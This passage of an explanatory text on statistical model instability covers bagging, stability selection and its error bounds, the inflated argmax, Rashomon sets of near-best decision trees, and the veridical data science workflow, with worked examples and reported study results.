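With the default settings, the trees agreed on 364 of the 12,700 test cases, or 2.9 per cent. Rayegan and colleagues then raised the number of measured configurations from 20 to 50 and changed how the program picks them. They also raised the minimum leaf size from two cases to three and scored splits by Gini impurity instead of entropy, which reacts more sharply to rare outcomes. With these changes, the trees agreed on 1,740 cases, or 13.7 per cent. Their recommendations also ranked best or tied for best on 119 data sets, up from 74.

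The structures remained about as different as before when Rayegan and colleagues compared which variables the trees used, giving more weight to those near the top. Four trees grown with the improved settings on one data set still differed markedly in their variables, thresholds and shape. Part of the improvement in predictions came from Turney's first remedy, since the program learned from more than twice as many cases. The extra cases were apparently enough to bring the predictions closer together, but not to make the program consistently choose the same one of many similar trees.

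Rayegan and colleagues conclude that structural instability is largely irreducible and does not need fixing, because trees that look different can still recommend the same thing. That is reasonable for an engineer who only wants a fast database. But the managers described at the start of their paper want to know what the analysts learned from the data, and they cannot get a single answer from twenty trees with different variables. Rayegan and colleagues also warn against treating the variables in any one tree as the explanation for its recommendation.

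Their evidence also does not rule out stabilising the structure, because they chose the settings to make predictions agree and did not test methods that select recurring rules or typical trees. Some remedies help with one goal but not another. Guidotti and Ruggieri found that discarding variables before fitting made the choice of variables more consistent, but Rayegan and colleagues dropped this step because it increased instability in their early trials. They suggest that with fewer variables, random variation in a single one can dominate the model.

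## What do averaging and repeated variable selection achieve?

An analyst can refit a model to many perturbed versions of the data and combine the results, instead of looking for one stable tree. If the fitting procedure is unstable, averaging the refits' predictions usually makes them more stable, but it leaves no single small model to read. Keeping the variables that appear often across the refits gives a short list, and under some assumptions the analyst can limit how many of them are there by chance.

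### Perturb, refit, average

In a 1996 paper, Breiman proposed reducing instability by repeatedly changing the data slightly and refitting the model, then averaging the predictions. He tried two kinds of change on simulated data with 60 cases and 30 variables, using subset selection to fit the equations. He measured the extra prediction error from having to guess how many variables the best equation has. This error was 10.5 for ordinary subset selection. It fell to 7.1 when he averaged 30 sets of equations, each fitted without ten of the cases, and to 4.9 when he instead added random noise to the outcomes before each refit.

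Ridge regression had an extra error of only 3.6 without averaging, so for linear equations, analysts can do as well with a smoother procedure as with averaging. Breiman recommended averaging mainly for trees and other nonlinear models, which had no simple stable alternative.

The best-known averaging method is bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", which Breiman introduced in *Bagging Predictors*. It fits a model to each of many bootstrap samples, then averages the predictions if the outcome is a number or takes a vote if it is a class. Subbagging does the same with smaller samples drawn without replacement.

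To see what averaging does, suppose a tree with a single split predicts a 10 per cent risk of a disease for patients below a certain age and a 40 per cent risk for those above it. The split age varies between refits, with a standard deviation of five years. The table compares a single tree with the average of many such trees, assuming that the split ages are normally distributed.

| Patient's age | One tree, cut at 50 | One tree, cut at 52 | Average, cuts centred on 50 | Average, cuts centred on 52 |
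|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 10% | 10.7% | 10.2% |
| 45 | 10% | 10% | 14.8% | 12.4% |
| 51 | 40% | 10% | 27.4% | 22.6% |
| 55 | 40% | 40% | 35.2% | 31.8% |
| 60 | 40% | 40% | 39.3% | 38.4% |

If losing a few cases moves the single tree's cut from 50 to 52, the predicted risk of a 51-year-old drops by 30 percentage points. If the same loss moves all the refits' cuts by two years, their average prediction for that person drops by only about five points, because averaging turns the step into a smooth curve. But the prediction for a 45-year-old, which did not change in the single tree, now changes slightly. Averaging replaces a large change for a few patients with small changes for many. It also blurs a real step, such as a benefit that begins on a person's 65th birthday.

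Voting can improve accuracy considerably, but it can also reduce it. Suppose that 90 per cent of patients with certain symptoms are ill, and that 60 per cent of refitted trees predict "ill" for them. One tree chosen at random is right 58 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58). The majority vote of many trees is almost always "ill", so it is right about 90 per cent of the time. If only 40 per cent of the trees predict "ill", voting lowers the accuracy from 42 to about 10 per cent.

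Breiman found that bagged classification trees, which vote on each case, made between 6 and 77 per cent fewer errors than single trees on 11 data sets. Bagging needed few refits. On simulated data with three classes, a single tree misclassified 29.1 per cent of cases, ten bagged trees 21.8 per cent, and 25 trees 19.4 per cent. Using 100 trees lowered the error rate by only another 0.1 percentage points.

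### What the reader loses

Breiman acknowledged that bagging trees loses "a simple and interpretable structure". The average of a hundred one-split trees is still readable, because it is equivalent to one curve for each variable. But a hundred trees with seven splits each contain 700 splits, and a patient's prediction depends on several of them in every tree. A program could rewrite the average as one tree, but combining two trees with eight leaves each can require 64 leaves, and each additional tree can multiply that number by eight.

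Averaging linear equations gives another linear equation, but usually a longer one. If one refit gives 2 × A + C and another gives 2 × B + C, their average is A + B + C, with three variables instead of two. Breiman found that averaging six-variable equations generally produced an equation with many more than six variables. The same tension between sparsity and stability appeared in the theorem of Xu and colleagues. Methods that take recurring rules from a forest discard much of the ensemble to produce a set short enough to read.

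### Counting how often a variable appears

An analyst who mainly wants to know which variables matter can count selections instead of averaging predictions. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned this idea into a general method. With the lasso, it works as follows:

1. Draw half of the cases at random, without replacement.
2. Run the lasso on them until it has selected q variables.
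3. Repeat this about 100 times and calculate each variable's selection frequency, the share of the half-samples in which the lasso selected it.
4. Keep every variable whose frequency is at least a threshold π, typically between 0.6 and 0.9.

The method produces a list of variables, so the analyst still has to fit a final equation using them. It also works with other selection procedures.

Its main attraction is a limit on mistakes. If p is the number of available variables, then under assumptions discussed below,

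expected number of false selections ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p).

A false selection is a variable on the final list whose true coefficient is zero. With 1,000 variables, 28 selections from each half-sample and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 784/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.98, so the list would contain less than one false selection on average over many data sets. The table shows how the limit for 1,000 variables depends on the analyst's choices.

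| Variables selected per half-sample | π = 0.6 | π = 0.75 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 28 | 3.92 | 1.57 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 12.50 | 5.00 | 3.13 |

The proof compares the two halves of a random split. Under the assumptions, the lasso selects any particular irrelevant variable from a half-sample with probability at most q/p, here 2.8 per cent. The two halves have no cases in common, so the probability that it selects the variable from both is at most 0.028², or about 0.08 per cent. A variable with a selection frequency of 0.9 is missing from at most a tenth of the first halves and a tenth of the second halves, so both halves select it in at least 80 per cent of the splits. For an irrelevant variable, the expected share of splits in which both halves select it is at most 0.08 per cent, so the probability that this share reaches 80 per cent is at most 0.000784/0.8,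 or 0.00098. Summing over at most 1,000 irrelevant variables gives the limit of 0.98.

The argument needs subsamples of half the data. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), which combines stability selection with boosting, notes that larger subsamples would require a different bound.

If the limit is 0.98 and the method returns 20 genes, a biologist can expect most of them to be relevant, but the same limit is no reason to trust a gene returned on its own. The limit is also more useful with many variables. For a hospital with 15 measurements per patient and a threshold of 0.9, the lasso could select at most three variables per half-sample without the limit exceeding one.

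### The assumptions behind the limit

The bound assumes that the cases are independent draws from the same population and that the selection procedure is no worse than random guessing. It also assumes that the irrelevant variables are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them would not change the probabilities of selection. Exchangeability holds, for example, if the irrelevant variables have the same distribution and are independent of one another and of the relevant ones. It fails if one irrelevant gene is strongly correlated with a relevant gene and another is not, because the lasso will select the first more often.

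Meinshausen and Bühlmann considered exchangeability unlikely in real data, so they tested stability selection on two genetic data sets with simulated outcomes, where they knew which variables were relevant. The number of false selections stayed close to the intended level. Stability selection found almost as many relevant variables as the lasso tuned by cross-validation, and far fewer irrelevant ones.

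In another test, they used 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with measurements of 4,088 genes. They left six genes unchanged and shuffled each of the others among the samples, which destroyed any link between those genes and vitamin production. The lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 of the shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by selection frequency, the top four were unshuffled.

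Repeating the selection does not help when the lasso makes the same mistake every time. In one simulation, the outcome is the sum of two independent variables plus noise, and a third variable has no effect of its own but is correlated with both. If each of these correlations is 0.6, the third variable's covariance with the outcome is 1.2, compared with 1 for each real cause. The lasso therefore keeps selecting the third variable, which would pass any threshold on selection frequency.

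Meinshausen and Bühlmann reduce this problem by giving each variable a randomly chosen penalty in every refit. The third variable sometimes gets a heavier penalty than the two real causes, and the lasso then leaves it out. In the simulation, the lasso selected the third variable much less often with random penalties, but still selected the two real causes almost every time. In the vitamin data, all six unshuffled genes ranked ahead of every shuffled one with random penalties.

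In *Variable selection with error control*, Shah and Samworth (2011) removed the assumptions about exchangeability and guessing. Their version always uses both halves of each random split, and the bound holds even with a single split. In exchange, the bound now limits the expected number of listed variables that the procedure would rarely select from a fresh sample of half the size, whether or not those variables are relevant.

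If "rarely" means with a probability of at most q/p, the earlier example again gives a limit of 0.98. But the misleading third variable in the simulation would not count towards this limit, because the lasso selects it nearly every time. The bound's weaker assumptions therefore lead to a weaker conclusion, since it limits false findings that are accidents of one sample but not errors that the procedure would repeat in every sample.

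Shah and Samworth also tightened the bound for cases where the share of splits in which both halves select a given variable has a single-peaked distribution. With 50 splits, the limit in the example then falls from 0.98 to about 0.34. The analyst can instead keep roughly the original limit and lower the threshold from 0.9 to 0.71, which lets more variables onto the list.

The original bound can be very cautious. Shah and Samworth compared it with a tighter bound, which relies on a somewhat stronger assumption about the distribution's shape, using measurements of 1,908 genes in 62 samples of colon tissue, 40 of them from tumours. They set the limit at 0.5 and selected eight genes from each half-sample. Over 128 random divisions into training and test samples, the original bound kept 1.1 genes on average, and the resulting models misclassified 21.7 per cent of the test samples. The tighter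 bound kept 5.1 genes and reduced the error to 15.8 per cent.

### Surrogates split the vote

Stability selection can miss the most important information in the data if several variables carry it. Faletto and Bien proved this for their example with two equally good test scores and a weaker, unrelated variable. As the sample grows, the lasso selects each score in about half the subsamples and the weaker variable in nearly all of them. With a threshold of 0.9, the list contains the weaker variable and neither score. A single run of the lasso would have included one of the scores.

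They also simulated 200 cases with ten surrogates for a strong hidden cause, ten weaker causes and 80 irrelevant variables. Many of the weaker causes were selected more often than any of the surrogates, and for most list lengths, stability selection predicted worse than the lasso alone. Yet its lists were the most stable of all the methods for most lengths because it consistently left out the surrogates, so judging the lists only by stability would have favored ones that omitted the strongest cause.

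One remedy, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann had already suggested, is to record how often the lasso selects at least one variable from a related group. The same kind of count helped with ascites and albumin in the hepatitis data. If the lasso selects one test score in half of the subsamples and the other in the rest, the group's selection frequency is 100 per cent.

Faletto and Bien developed this into cluster stability selection. The analyst supplies the groups or forms them from the correlations between variables, and the method keeps the groups that the lasso selects often enough. It then represents each group in the final equation in one of three ways:

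- The plain average of its variables works best if they are equally accurate.
- An average weighted by selection frequency gives less weight to poorer measurements.
- The most frequently selected variable alone keeps the equation short, but in their tests it made both prediction and stability worse than averaging did.

In the simulation, both kinds of average improved prediction because the surrogates' measurement errors partly cancelled out. Faletto and Bien also tested the method on 1,058 samples of a small flowering plant, using 1,000 genetic markers to predict flowering time. They grouped the markers by correlation because neighbouring markers are often strongly correlated. The weighted average gave the best predictions. For equations of 20 to 35 terms, where prediction was best, the two averaging versions were also the most stable.

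The reader of such an equation learns that a region of the genome is associated with flowering time, but not which marker is responsible. Large groups are also more likely to be selected. If the lasso selects each of 50 irrelevant variables independently in 5 per cent of the subsamples, it selects at least one of them in about 92 per cent, so the group passes a threshold of 0.9. This effect is smaller when the variables are closely correlated, because they compete with one another, but a group of unrelated variables could pass the threshold through its size alone. Shah and Samworth's bound also applies to groups, but it would not prevent this, because the procedure selects such a group often.

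### Returning every close contender

Averaging smooths a model's predicted probabilities, but a hard choice remains if the program must then name a single class. A patient with probabilities of 51 per cent for infection and 49 per cent for cancer can still switch after a tiny change. In 2024, Jake Soloff, Rina Foygel Barber and Rebecca Willett proposed a rule called the inflated argmax, which returns every class that is close to winning. (The ordinary argmax returns only the class with the highest probability.)

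Edelhertz and colleagues give the exact definition. The rule returns a class if moving the list of probabilities by a distance of less than ε would be enough to make that class lead all others by at least ε/√2. With two classes, this means that the rule also returns the runner-up whenever it trails by less than ε/√2. For ε = 0.05, the margin is about 3.5 percentage points:

| Infection | Cancer | Ordinary rule | Inflated argmax |
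|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | Infection | Infection or cancer |
| 49% | 51% | Cancer | Infection or cancer |
| 55% | 45% | Infection | Infection |

The new rule also has thresholds where a small change alters its answer. If the gap grows from 3 to 4 points, the answer changes from "infection or cancer" to "infection". But these two answers overlap, whereas "infection" and "cancer" contradict each other. The rule gives less specific answers, so analysts need to report how many classes it returns on average.

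An analyst can use the same rule to choose between models by replacing the class probabilities with the share of refits that select each model. Suppose an analyst refits a tree to many subsamples, and test A comes first in 51 per cent of the refits and test B in 49 per cent. The ordinary argmax reports only A, while the inflated argmax reports both, so a doctor can see that the data do not settle the choice.

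The rule works less well for whole trees. If each of 100 refits produces a different tree, each tree has a share of 1 per cent, and the rule with ε = 0.05 returns all 100. The analyst would first have to group similar trees or ask a narrower question, such as which variable is used for the first split.

### A test on causes of death

Edelhertz and colleagues tested subbagging and the inflated argmax on verbal autopsies, in which interviewers ask relatives about a dead person's symptoms and medical history. Health agencies use these interviews where doctors rarely perform full autopsies. They trained the models on 6,115 deaths and used them to predict one of five broad causes for each of another 1,726 deaths in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania.

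For each method, Edelhertz and colleagues removed one training case at a time, 500 times in all, and recorded how often the predicted cause of each test death changed. They then did the same for averages of 500 models, each fitted to half the training cases. The table gives the average share of changed predictions and the share for the test death whose prediction changed most often. Gradient boosting, in the first row, adds up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.

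| Method | Average: one model / subbagged | Worst death: one model / subbagged | Worst death: subbagged, inflated argmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 15.9% / 0.3% | 100% / 83% | 0% |
| Neural network | 15.5% / 1.1% | 99% / 91% | 2% |
| Decision tree | 0.2% / 1.3% | 16% / 91% | 19% |
| Heavily restricted decision tree | Below 0.1% / 0.3% | 0.4% / 79% | 0% |
| Logistic regression | 0.1% / 0.5% | 21% / 72% | 29% |

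Subbagging made the two unstable methods far more stable. Each training case is missing from about half of the subsamples, so removing it leaves about half of the models unchanged. An influential case therefore has much less effect on the average than on a single model.

The same averaging over subsamples made the three stable methods less stable. Each subsample leaves out half of the data, a much larger change than removing one case, so the models in the ensemble disagree with one another. The average of finitely many models therefore depends partly on which subsamples the program drew. Edelhertz and colleagues confirmed this with naive Bayes, another stable classifier. When they redrew the subsamples without removing any case, the ensemble's predictions changed about as much as when they had removed one.

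Adding subsamples reduces instability only slowly. If each model were equally likely to vote for either of two causes, the share of votes for one cause would vary by about 2.2 percentage points with 500 models and by 1 point with 2,500. Even a 1-point variation can change the prediction for a death where the two causes are almost tied. For naive Bayes, the prediction for the least stable death changed 98 per cent of the time with 500 models and 98.5 per cent with 2,500.

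The inflated argmax removed most of these changes, because they mainly affected near ties. For the neural network, it returned an average of 1.06 causes per death. The share of deaths with a single, correct predicted cause fell from 59 to 57 per cent, while the returned causes included the true one for 61 per cent. Without subbagging, the inflated argmax was much less effective, and predictions still changed for 12 per cent of deaths on average.

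These figures count two answers as fully consistent if one contains the other. If "infection" and "infection or cancer" count as only half consistent, the worst result for the neural network with both remedies rises from 2 per cent to 49 per cent, while the average rises only from almost zero to 1.2 per cent.

How stable the decision tree appears also depends on the test. Removing one of 6,115 cases rarely changed its predictions, but when Edelhertz and colleagues refitted it to bootstrap samples, 31.7 per cent of predictions changed on average. Subbagging reduced this to 12.5 per cent. An analyst who expects to lose a few records might therefore keep the single tree, but one who expects a new survey would have good reason to average many trees.

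### Averaging near-best trees

Edelhertz and colleagues also tried averaging over the Rashomon set of near-best trees. Every tree in the set is fitted to all of the data, so none has the disadvantage of being fitted to only half of the cases. Removing cases changes which trees are in the set, but many remain and give the same predictions as before.

The verbal autopsies had too many variables for a program to list all the near-best trees, so this part of the study used other data. In a data set of home-equity credit applications, the researchers removed 1,000 of the 7,844 training cases at a time. Predictions from a single tree changed 4.1 per cent of the time on average, and both the Rashomon average and subbagging reduced this rate to 0.5 per cent. On a small artificial data set built to have many near-best trees, the Rashomon average reduced the rate from 27.5 to 8.0 per cent, and subbagging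 reduced it further, to 3.3 per cent.

Averaging can help only if the models sometimes disagree. The 5,497 near-best trees in the credit data produced only 347 distinct sets of predictions, so the researchers removed duplicates and grouped similar trees before taking a vote. But more disagreement did not reliably increase stability. In the artificial data, trees built with one setting of the tree-building program disagreed on 24 per cent of predictions, and those built with another disagreed on 22 per cent. After the removal and grouping, the predictions changed 15.1 per cent of the time with the first setting and 8.0 per cent with the second.

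These results concern the predicted classes, not the structure of the models. A health ministry that wants consistent statistics on causes of death can use an averaged prediction without examining the individual trees. But an epidemiologist who wants to know which symptoms distinguish infections from heart disease would have to compare the variables and thresholds in the refitted trees, because these results don't show whether the trees used the same symptoms.

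## Should analysts report many good models instead of one?

Averaging near-best models makes predictions steadier, but it hides how the models differ. An analyst can instead list the near-best models and report what they have in common. For example, if every near-best tree relies on age, that finding does not depend on which tree the algorithm returns.

### The Rashomon set

The definition starts from a class of models F, such as all trees with at most three levels, and a loss L, which measures how badly a model fits the data. The Rashomon set is

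R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + ε},

where L(best) is the lowest loss in the class and ε is a margin that the analyst chooses. If the best tree has a loss of 0.30 and ε is 0.02, the set contains every tree with a loss of at most 0.32. For trees, the loss is usually the error rate plus a small penalty for each leaf.

This set has a direct connection to instability. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, prove that if an analyst deletes any m of n cases, the new best tree was already in the original set, provided that ε is at least 2m/n. Deleting m cases can remove at most m of a tree's errors, so a tree that was far behind cannot become the best one. (The factor of two leaves room for the penalty on leaves.)

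McTavish and colleagues used a margin of 0.02 for their lists of near-best trees. Each list therefore contains every tree that an exact search with the same depth limit could return if any 1 per cent of the cases were removed. The guarantee does not cover greedy programs, whose trees may fall outside the margin, or bootstrap samples, which leave out far more cases.

### Listing every good tree

With only ten yes/no variables, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees of up to four levels, far too many to check one by one. TreeFARMS, the program that Xin and colleagues introduced, builds trees piece by piece and discards any incomplete tree that cannot end up in the set. Suppose the limit on loss is 0.32 and each leaf adds 0.01 to the loss. If the finished leaves of a three-leaf tree misclassify 30 per cent of all cases, its loss will be at least 0.33 even if the rest of the tree makes no errors.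 The program can skip every tree that begins this way.

TreeFARMS took about 3 seconds on the COMPAS data and 270 seconds on a survey about coupons for bars. On an artificial data set, it found about 100 million good trees in 46 seconds. Xin and colleagues also looked for good trees by refitting ordinary tree programs to many subsets of the data, but this produced only about 20,000 distinct trees, most of them outside the set of good trees. Refitting shows which models a procedure tends to return, but it misses nearly all of the other good ones.

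The list can be too long to store. With a lower penalty on leaves and a limit 15 per cent above the best loss, the COMPAS data gave about 10¹² trees. Analysts can then draw a random sample from the set, or use a program that produces the best trees first and stops on request. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents such a program, called SORTD. For each possible split, it keeps sorted lists of the possible left and right subtrees. If the best left subtrees have losses of 0.10 and 0.40 and the best right ones 0.10 and 0.32, the best combination has a loss of 0.20, followed by 0.42 and 0.50. The program works out later combinations only when it needs them.

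SORTD was up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS and used as little as a tenth of the memory. Both programs accept only yes/no variables, so the analyst must first turn a variable like age into questions such as "over 50?". Computing time still grows steeply with tree depth, and the tests of SORTD stopped at five levels.

### How much good models rely on a variable

Analysts can't read a million trees, so they need a summary. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines model reliance, a form of permutation importance, as the model's loss after shuffling a variable divided by its loss before. A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable, and a value of 2 means shuffling doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the Rashomon set.

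In an invented example, 400 patients take three tests, A, B and C. Half are positive on A. Half of the A-positive patients and half of the others have a high level of a hormone. The 100 patients who are positive on A and have a high hormone level are ill. The true hormone level is unknown, but two laboratories estimate it, one with test B and the other with test C. In each of the four groups of 100 patients defined by A and the true hormone level, B is wrong for ten patients and C is wrong for twelve others.

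This example covers all trees with at most two questions, with ε = 0.02 and no penalty on leaves. The best rule, "ill if A and B", misclassifies 20 patients, and "ill if A and C" misclassifies 24. Every other rule misclassifies at least 100. Shuffling A raises the first rule's expected error from 5 to 27.5 per cent, so its reliance on A, the ratio of the two errors, is 5.5. The table gives the other values.

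| Rule for "ill" | Error | Reliance on A | Reliance on B | Reliance on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5% | 5.5 | 5.0 | 1 |
| A and C | 6% | 4.7 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Range over the set | | 4.7 to 5.5 | 1 to 5.0 | 1 to 4.2 |

Test A matters in every good model, while B and C each matter in only one of the two rules. A doctor who saw only the best tree would conclude that B was essential and C useless. If the hospital lost the records of five A-positive patients for whom only C was wrong, the best tree would switch to C and the doctor would conclude the opposite. The ranges would barely change, because both rules would still be in the set.

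Fisher and colleagues' definition also allows the analyst to shuffle several variables together. If the analyst shuffles B and C together, the reliance on the pair runs from 4.2 to 5.0, so every good model needs some measurement of the hormone. From these ranges, the analyst can conclude that A and the hormone matter but cannot tell which laboratory is better.

To measure how much a model relies on information that only one variable provides, Fisher and colleagues propose shuffling that variable only among cases that match on all the others. In the example, this lowers the first rule's reliance on B from 5.0 to 2.9, because C carries much of the same information. But with many variables, few cases match exactly, so this measure is harder to estimate.

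In the survey about bar coupons, Xin and colleagues found that two variables recording how often people went to bars had by far the highest minimum and maximum reliance across the good trees. In the COMPAS data, by contrast, variables that counted prior offences were very important to some good trees, but the range of reliance for any one of them does not show that every good tree needed it.

Fisher and colleagues used the upper end of the range to study COMPAS, a model they could not inspect. They fitted flexible models that predicted people's COMPAS scores and asked how heavily any accurate one could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and variables that might stand in for them were probably not the main factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in their class relied on these variables as much as COMPAS did.

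### How many trees are enough?

Arslan and colleagues tested whether a short list of good trees ranks variables by importance in the same order as a long one. They measured a variable's importance by removing it, listing the best trees again and recording how much their losses rose. On 29 data sets, each resampled 20 times, they compared the rankings from the best tree and from the best 100 trees with the ranking from the best 10,000.

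| Ranking based on | Top five variables agree (Jaccard index of at least 0.8) | Full ranking agrees (Kendall's tau of at least 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Best tree | 19 of 29 data sets | 5 of 29 |
| Best 100 trees | 26 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

The first standard is fairly strict, since two lists of five that share four variables score only 0.67. So the best tree was often enough to identify the leading variables but rarely enough to rank them all. A hundred trees did much better, but their full ranking still fell short on 12 data sets.

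The test shows how much the ranking depends on the length of the list, but not whether the ranking stays the same when the data change. Removing variables one at a time also understates the importance of surrogates. In the hormone example, the lowest error rises to 25 per cent without A but only to 6 per cent without B, and does not change without C. By this measure the hormone hardly matters, although every good rule depends on it.

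### The margin and the model class

One objection to Rashomon sets is that the analyst can change the answer by changing ε. The hormone example shows how far this can go:

| ε | Range for A | Range for B | Range for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 4.7 to 5.5 | 1 to 5.0 | 1 to 4.2 |
| 0.20 | 1 to 5.5 | 1 to 5.0 | 1 to 4.2 |

The smallest margin leaves only the best rule, so the set is no more informative than a single tree. If the margin is as large as possible, the set includes a "tree" that classifies everyone as healthy, which makes even A seem unnecessary.

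The data can help rule out margins that are too strict or too generous. The two good rules differ by four errors, and the standard error of that difference is about 6.6, so these data are too few to tell which rule is better. A margin of 0.005 is too strict because it excludes a rule that may well be the best in the population. A margin of 0.20 is too generous because it includes the rule that calls everyone healthy, which makes 80 more errors than the best rule, too many to plausibly be due to chance. An analyst who is mainly worried about lost records can instead use Xin and colleagues' result and set ε to twice the share of cases that might be missing. Reporting the ranges for several margins is better than choosing one.

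The choice of model class is a more serious difficulty. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared several kinds of model on data from the credit-scoring company FICO, where the task is to predict whether a borrower will default. Four of them had almost the same accuracy but relied on different variables:

| Model | Accuracy | Outside risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
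|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The share of the credit limit in use was the most important of the three variables for logistic regression and irrelevant to the additive model. A range calculated from logistic regressions alone could therefore have excluded the additive model's result. Fisher and colleagues point out that their range holds for any fitting procedure that returns a model from the chosen class, but it may not hold for models outside that class. A wider class makes the conclusions safer but also widens the ranges, and no program can list every good model of every kind.

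### Repeating the analysis on resampled data

The set of good models can also change with the data. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, drew 500 bootstrap samples from an artificial data set with 124 cases and listed the good trees for each sample. The number of trees ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. In one sample, the trees' reliance on one variable ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, where 0 means no reliance. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36. An analyst with the first sample would conclude that good models can do without the variable, while an analyst with the second would conclude that all of them need it.

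In earlier work, Xin and colleagues deleted 1 per cent of the cases from another coupon survey and found that most trees that had scored well before still did, though the best tree could change. The two results are compatible because a bootstrap sample changes the data far more than deleting 1 per cent of the cases does.

Donnelly and colleagues' remedy is to combine the two approaches. They list the good models for each bootstrap sample and calculate how important a variable is to each one. The Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID) for variable j is then

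RID(k) = average over bootstrap samples of (good models in which j's importance is at most k)/(all good models for that sample).

Each sample counts equally, however many good models it has. Suppose three samples have 10, 100 and 1,000 good trees, and a variable has positive importance in 9, 50 and 100 of them. The shares are 90, 50 and 10 per cent, and their average is 50 per cent. Pooling all the trees would give 14 per cent, because most of the trees come from the third sample.

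In simulations where the true process was known, Donnelly and colleagues used one training set to calculate a range for each variable's importance. They then checked how often the range contained the importance that the true process gave in 500 new data sets. RID's ranges did so 95 per cent of the time, while every rival method they tested almost always missed for at least one variable. They also calculated ranges from 50 independent data sets and compared them in pairs. In noisy data, the median overlap (1 means identical ranges) was 0.69 for RID and below 0.55 for methods that used only one Rashomon set per data set. Multiplying the margin ε by 0.75 or 1.25 hardly affected RID's results, but this covers only a narrow span of margins.

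The theory behind RID assumes that models with nearly the same loss as the true process also give each variable nearly the same importance. Surrogate variables can violate this assumption. If two thermometers always agree, for example, a model can use the wrong one without any increase in loss. RID would then divide the importance between them, even if only one measured the machine that was causing the fault.

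Donnelly and colleagues used RID to look for genes associated with high HIV activity in infected immune cells. They used 14,614 cells and the 100 most promising variables. A little-studied gene called LINC00486 came first, with positive importance in an average of 78.4 per cent of the good trees. But in 96.2 per cent of the bootstrap samples, the range of importance included zero, so there was usually at least one good tree that did not need the gene. They therefore go too far in presenting the result as strong evidence that the gene is necessary for good models. LINC00486 is still a good candidate for a laboratory experiment, which is how they propose to use such results. However, all the cells came from two donors, and resampling cells cannot show whether the pattern holds in other people.

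The HIV analysis used 738 bootstrap samples, enough to give 95 per cent confidence that the error due to the limited number of samples was below five percentage points. In a timing test on almost the same data, each sample took about 52 minutes. At that rate, the full analysis would take about 27 days on one machine, or 16 hours on 40. With 25 variables instead of 100, each sample took a minute and a half.

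### Threat or opportunity?

Breiman thought having many good models for the same data threatened the conclusions statisticians draw from them. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes his example of two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual checks but give "different pictures of nature's mechanism".

Rudin agrees that no single model can settle the matter but considers it useful to have many good models. If good models fill a large part of a complex class, and every complex model has a simple one close to it, some of the good models are probably simple. Rudin and colleagues found a tree with seven leaves that was about 72 per cent accurate on the FICO data, which is close to the accuracy of the models in the table above. They argue that Breiman was wrong to expect a general conflict between accuracy and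 simplicity, at least for tabular data with noisy outcomes.

A large set also gives people a choice. A bank might want a tree in which more missed payments never lower the predicted risk, or one that treats two groups of applicants more equally. It can search the set for such a tree instead of designing a new fitting procedure for every request. Rudin and colleagues point to TimberTrek, an interactive program that lets users explore the 1,365 best trees for the COMPAS data.

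This is a good way to find a usable model, but the choice itself provides no evidence about the world. If a Colorado judge had searched a thousand equally accurate trees for one that split on District N, the judge would have learned nothing about the district by finding it. But people who choose a model using independent knowledge, such as a chemical law, add information that the data lacked.

In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) compares the problem to a lack of identification in causal research, where several causal explanations fit the observable data equally well. Collecting more data of the same kind will not distinguish between them, and averaging contradictory explanations rarely gives the right one. In the hormone example, an average would give B and C some credit each, which would not help a hospital decide which laboratory to keep.

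D'Amour argues that analysts have to go back to the problem. They can state more exactly what they want from a model, add knowledge of the subject or collect better data. Listing the good models can help analysts collect better data, because it shows where the models disagree. The two laboratories gave different results for 88 of the 400 patients. A more accurate test on those patients would show which laboratory is right more often, while another thousand patients on whom B and C agreed would not help.

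Much of this dispute arises because the two sides are asking different questions. Breiman and D'Amour are mainly right about attempts to identify the true model, and Rudin is right that analysts can often make useful statements without identifying it. But Rudin also recommends RID as a way to get causal information about the process behind the data, and agreement among good models is not enough to establish causation. In the earlier hospital example with unrecorded severity, RID would rank the drug as important even though it had no effect on survival.

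### Perturbing the analyst's choices

Listing every good tree still leaves out many decisions the analyst made before fitting, such as how to handle missing values. *Veridical Data Science* (Yu and Kumbier, 2019) proposes a workflow that tests these decisions too. It is based on predictability, computability and stability (PCS): a model should predict well on new data, the analysis should be feasible to compute, and the conclusions should hold under reasonable changes to the data and to the analyst's choices.

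When the aim is to draw a conclusion from fitted models, the workflow has four steps:

1. Turn the question into one that data can answer, and decide in advance which result to examine, which changes to try and how to measure stability.
2. Fit the candidate models and discard those that predict too poorly.
3. Calculate the result for every remaining model on every perturbed version of the data.
4. Report how much the result varies, for example by giving its 10th and 90th percentiles.

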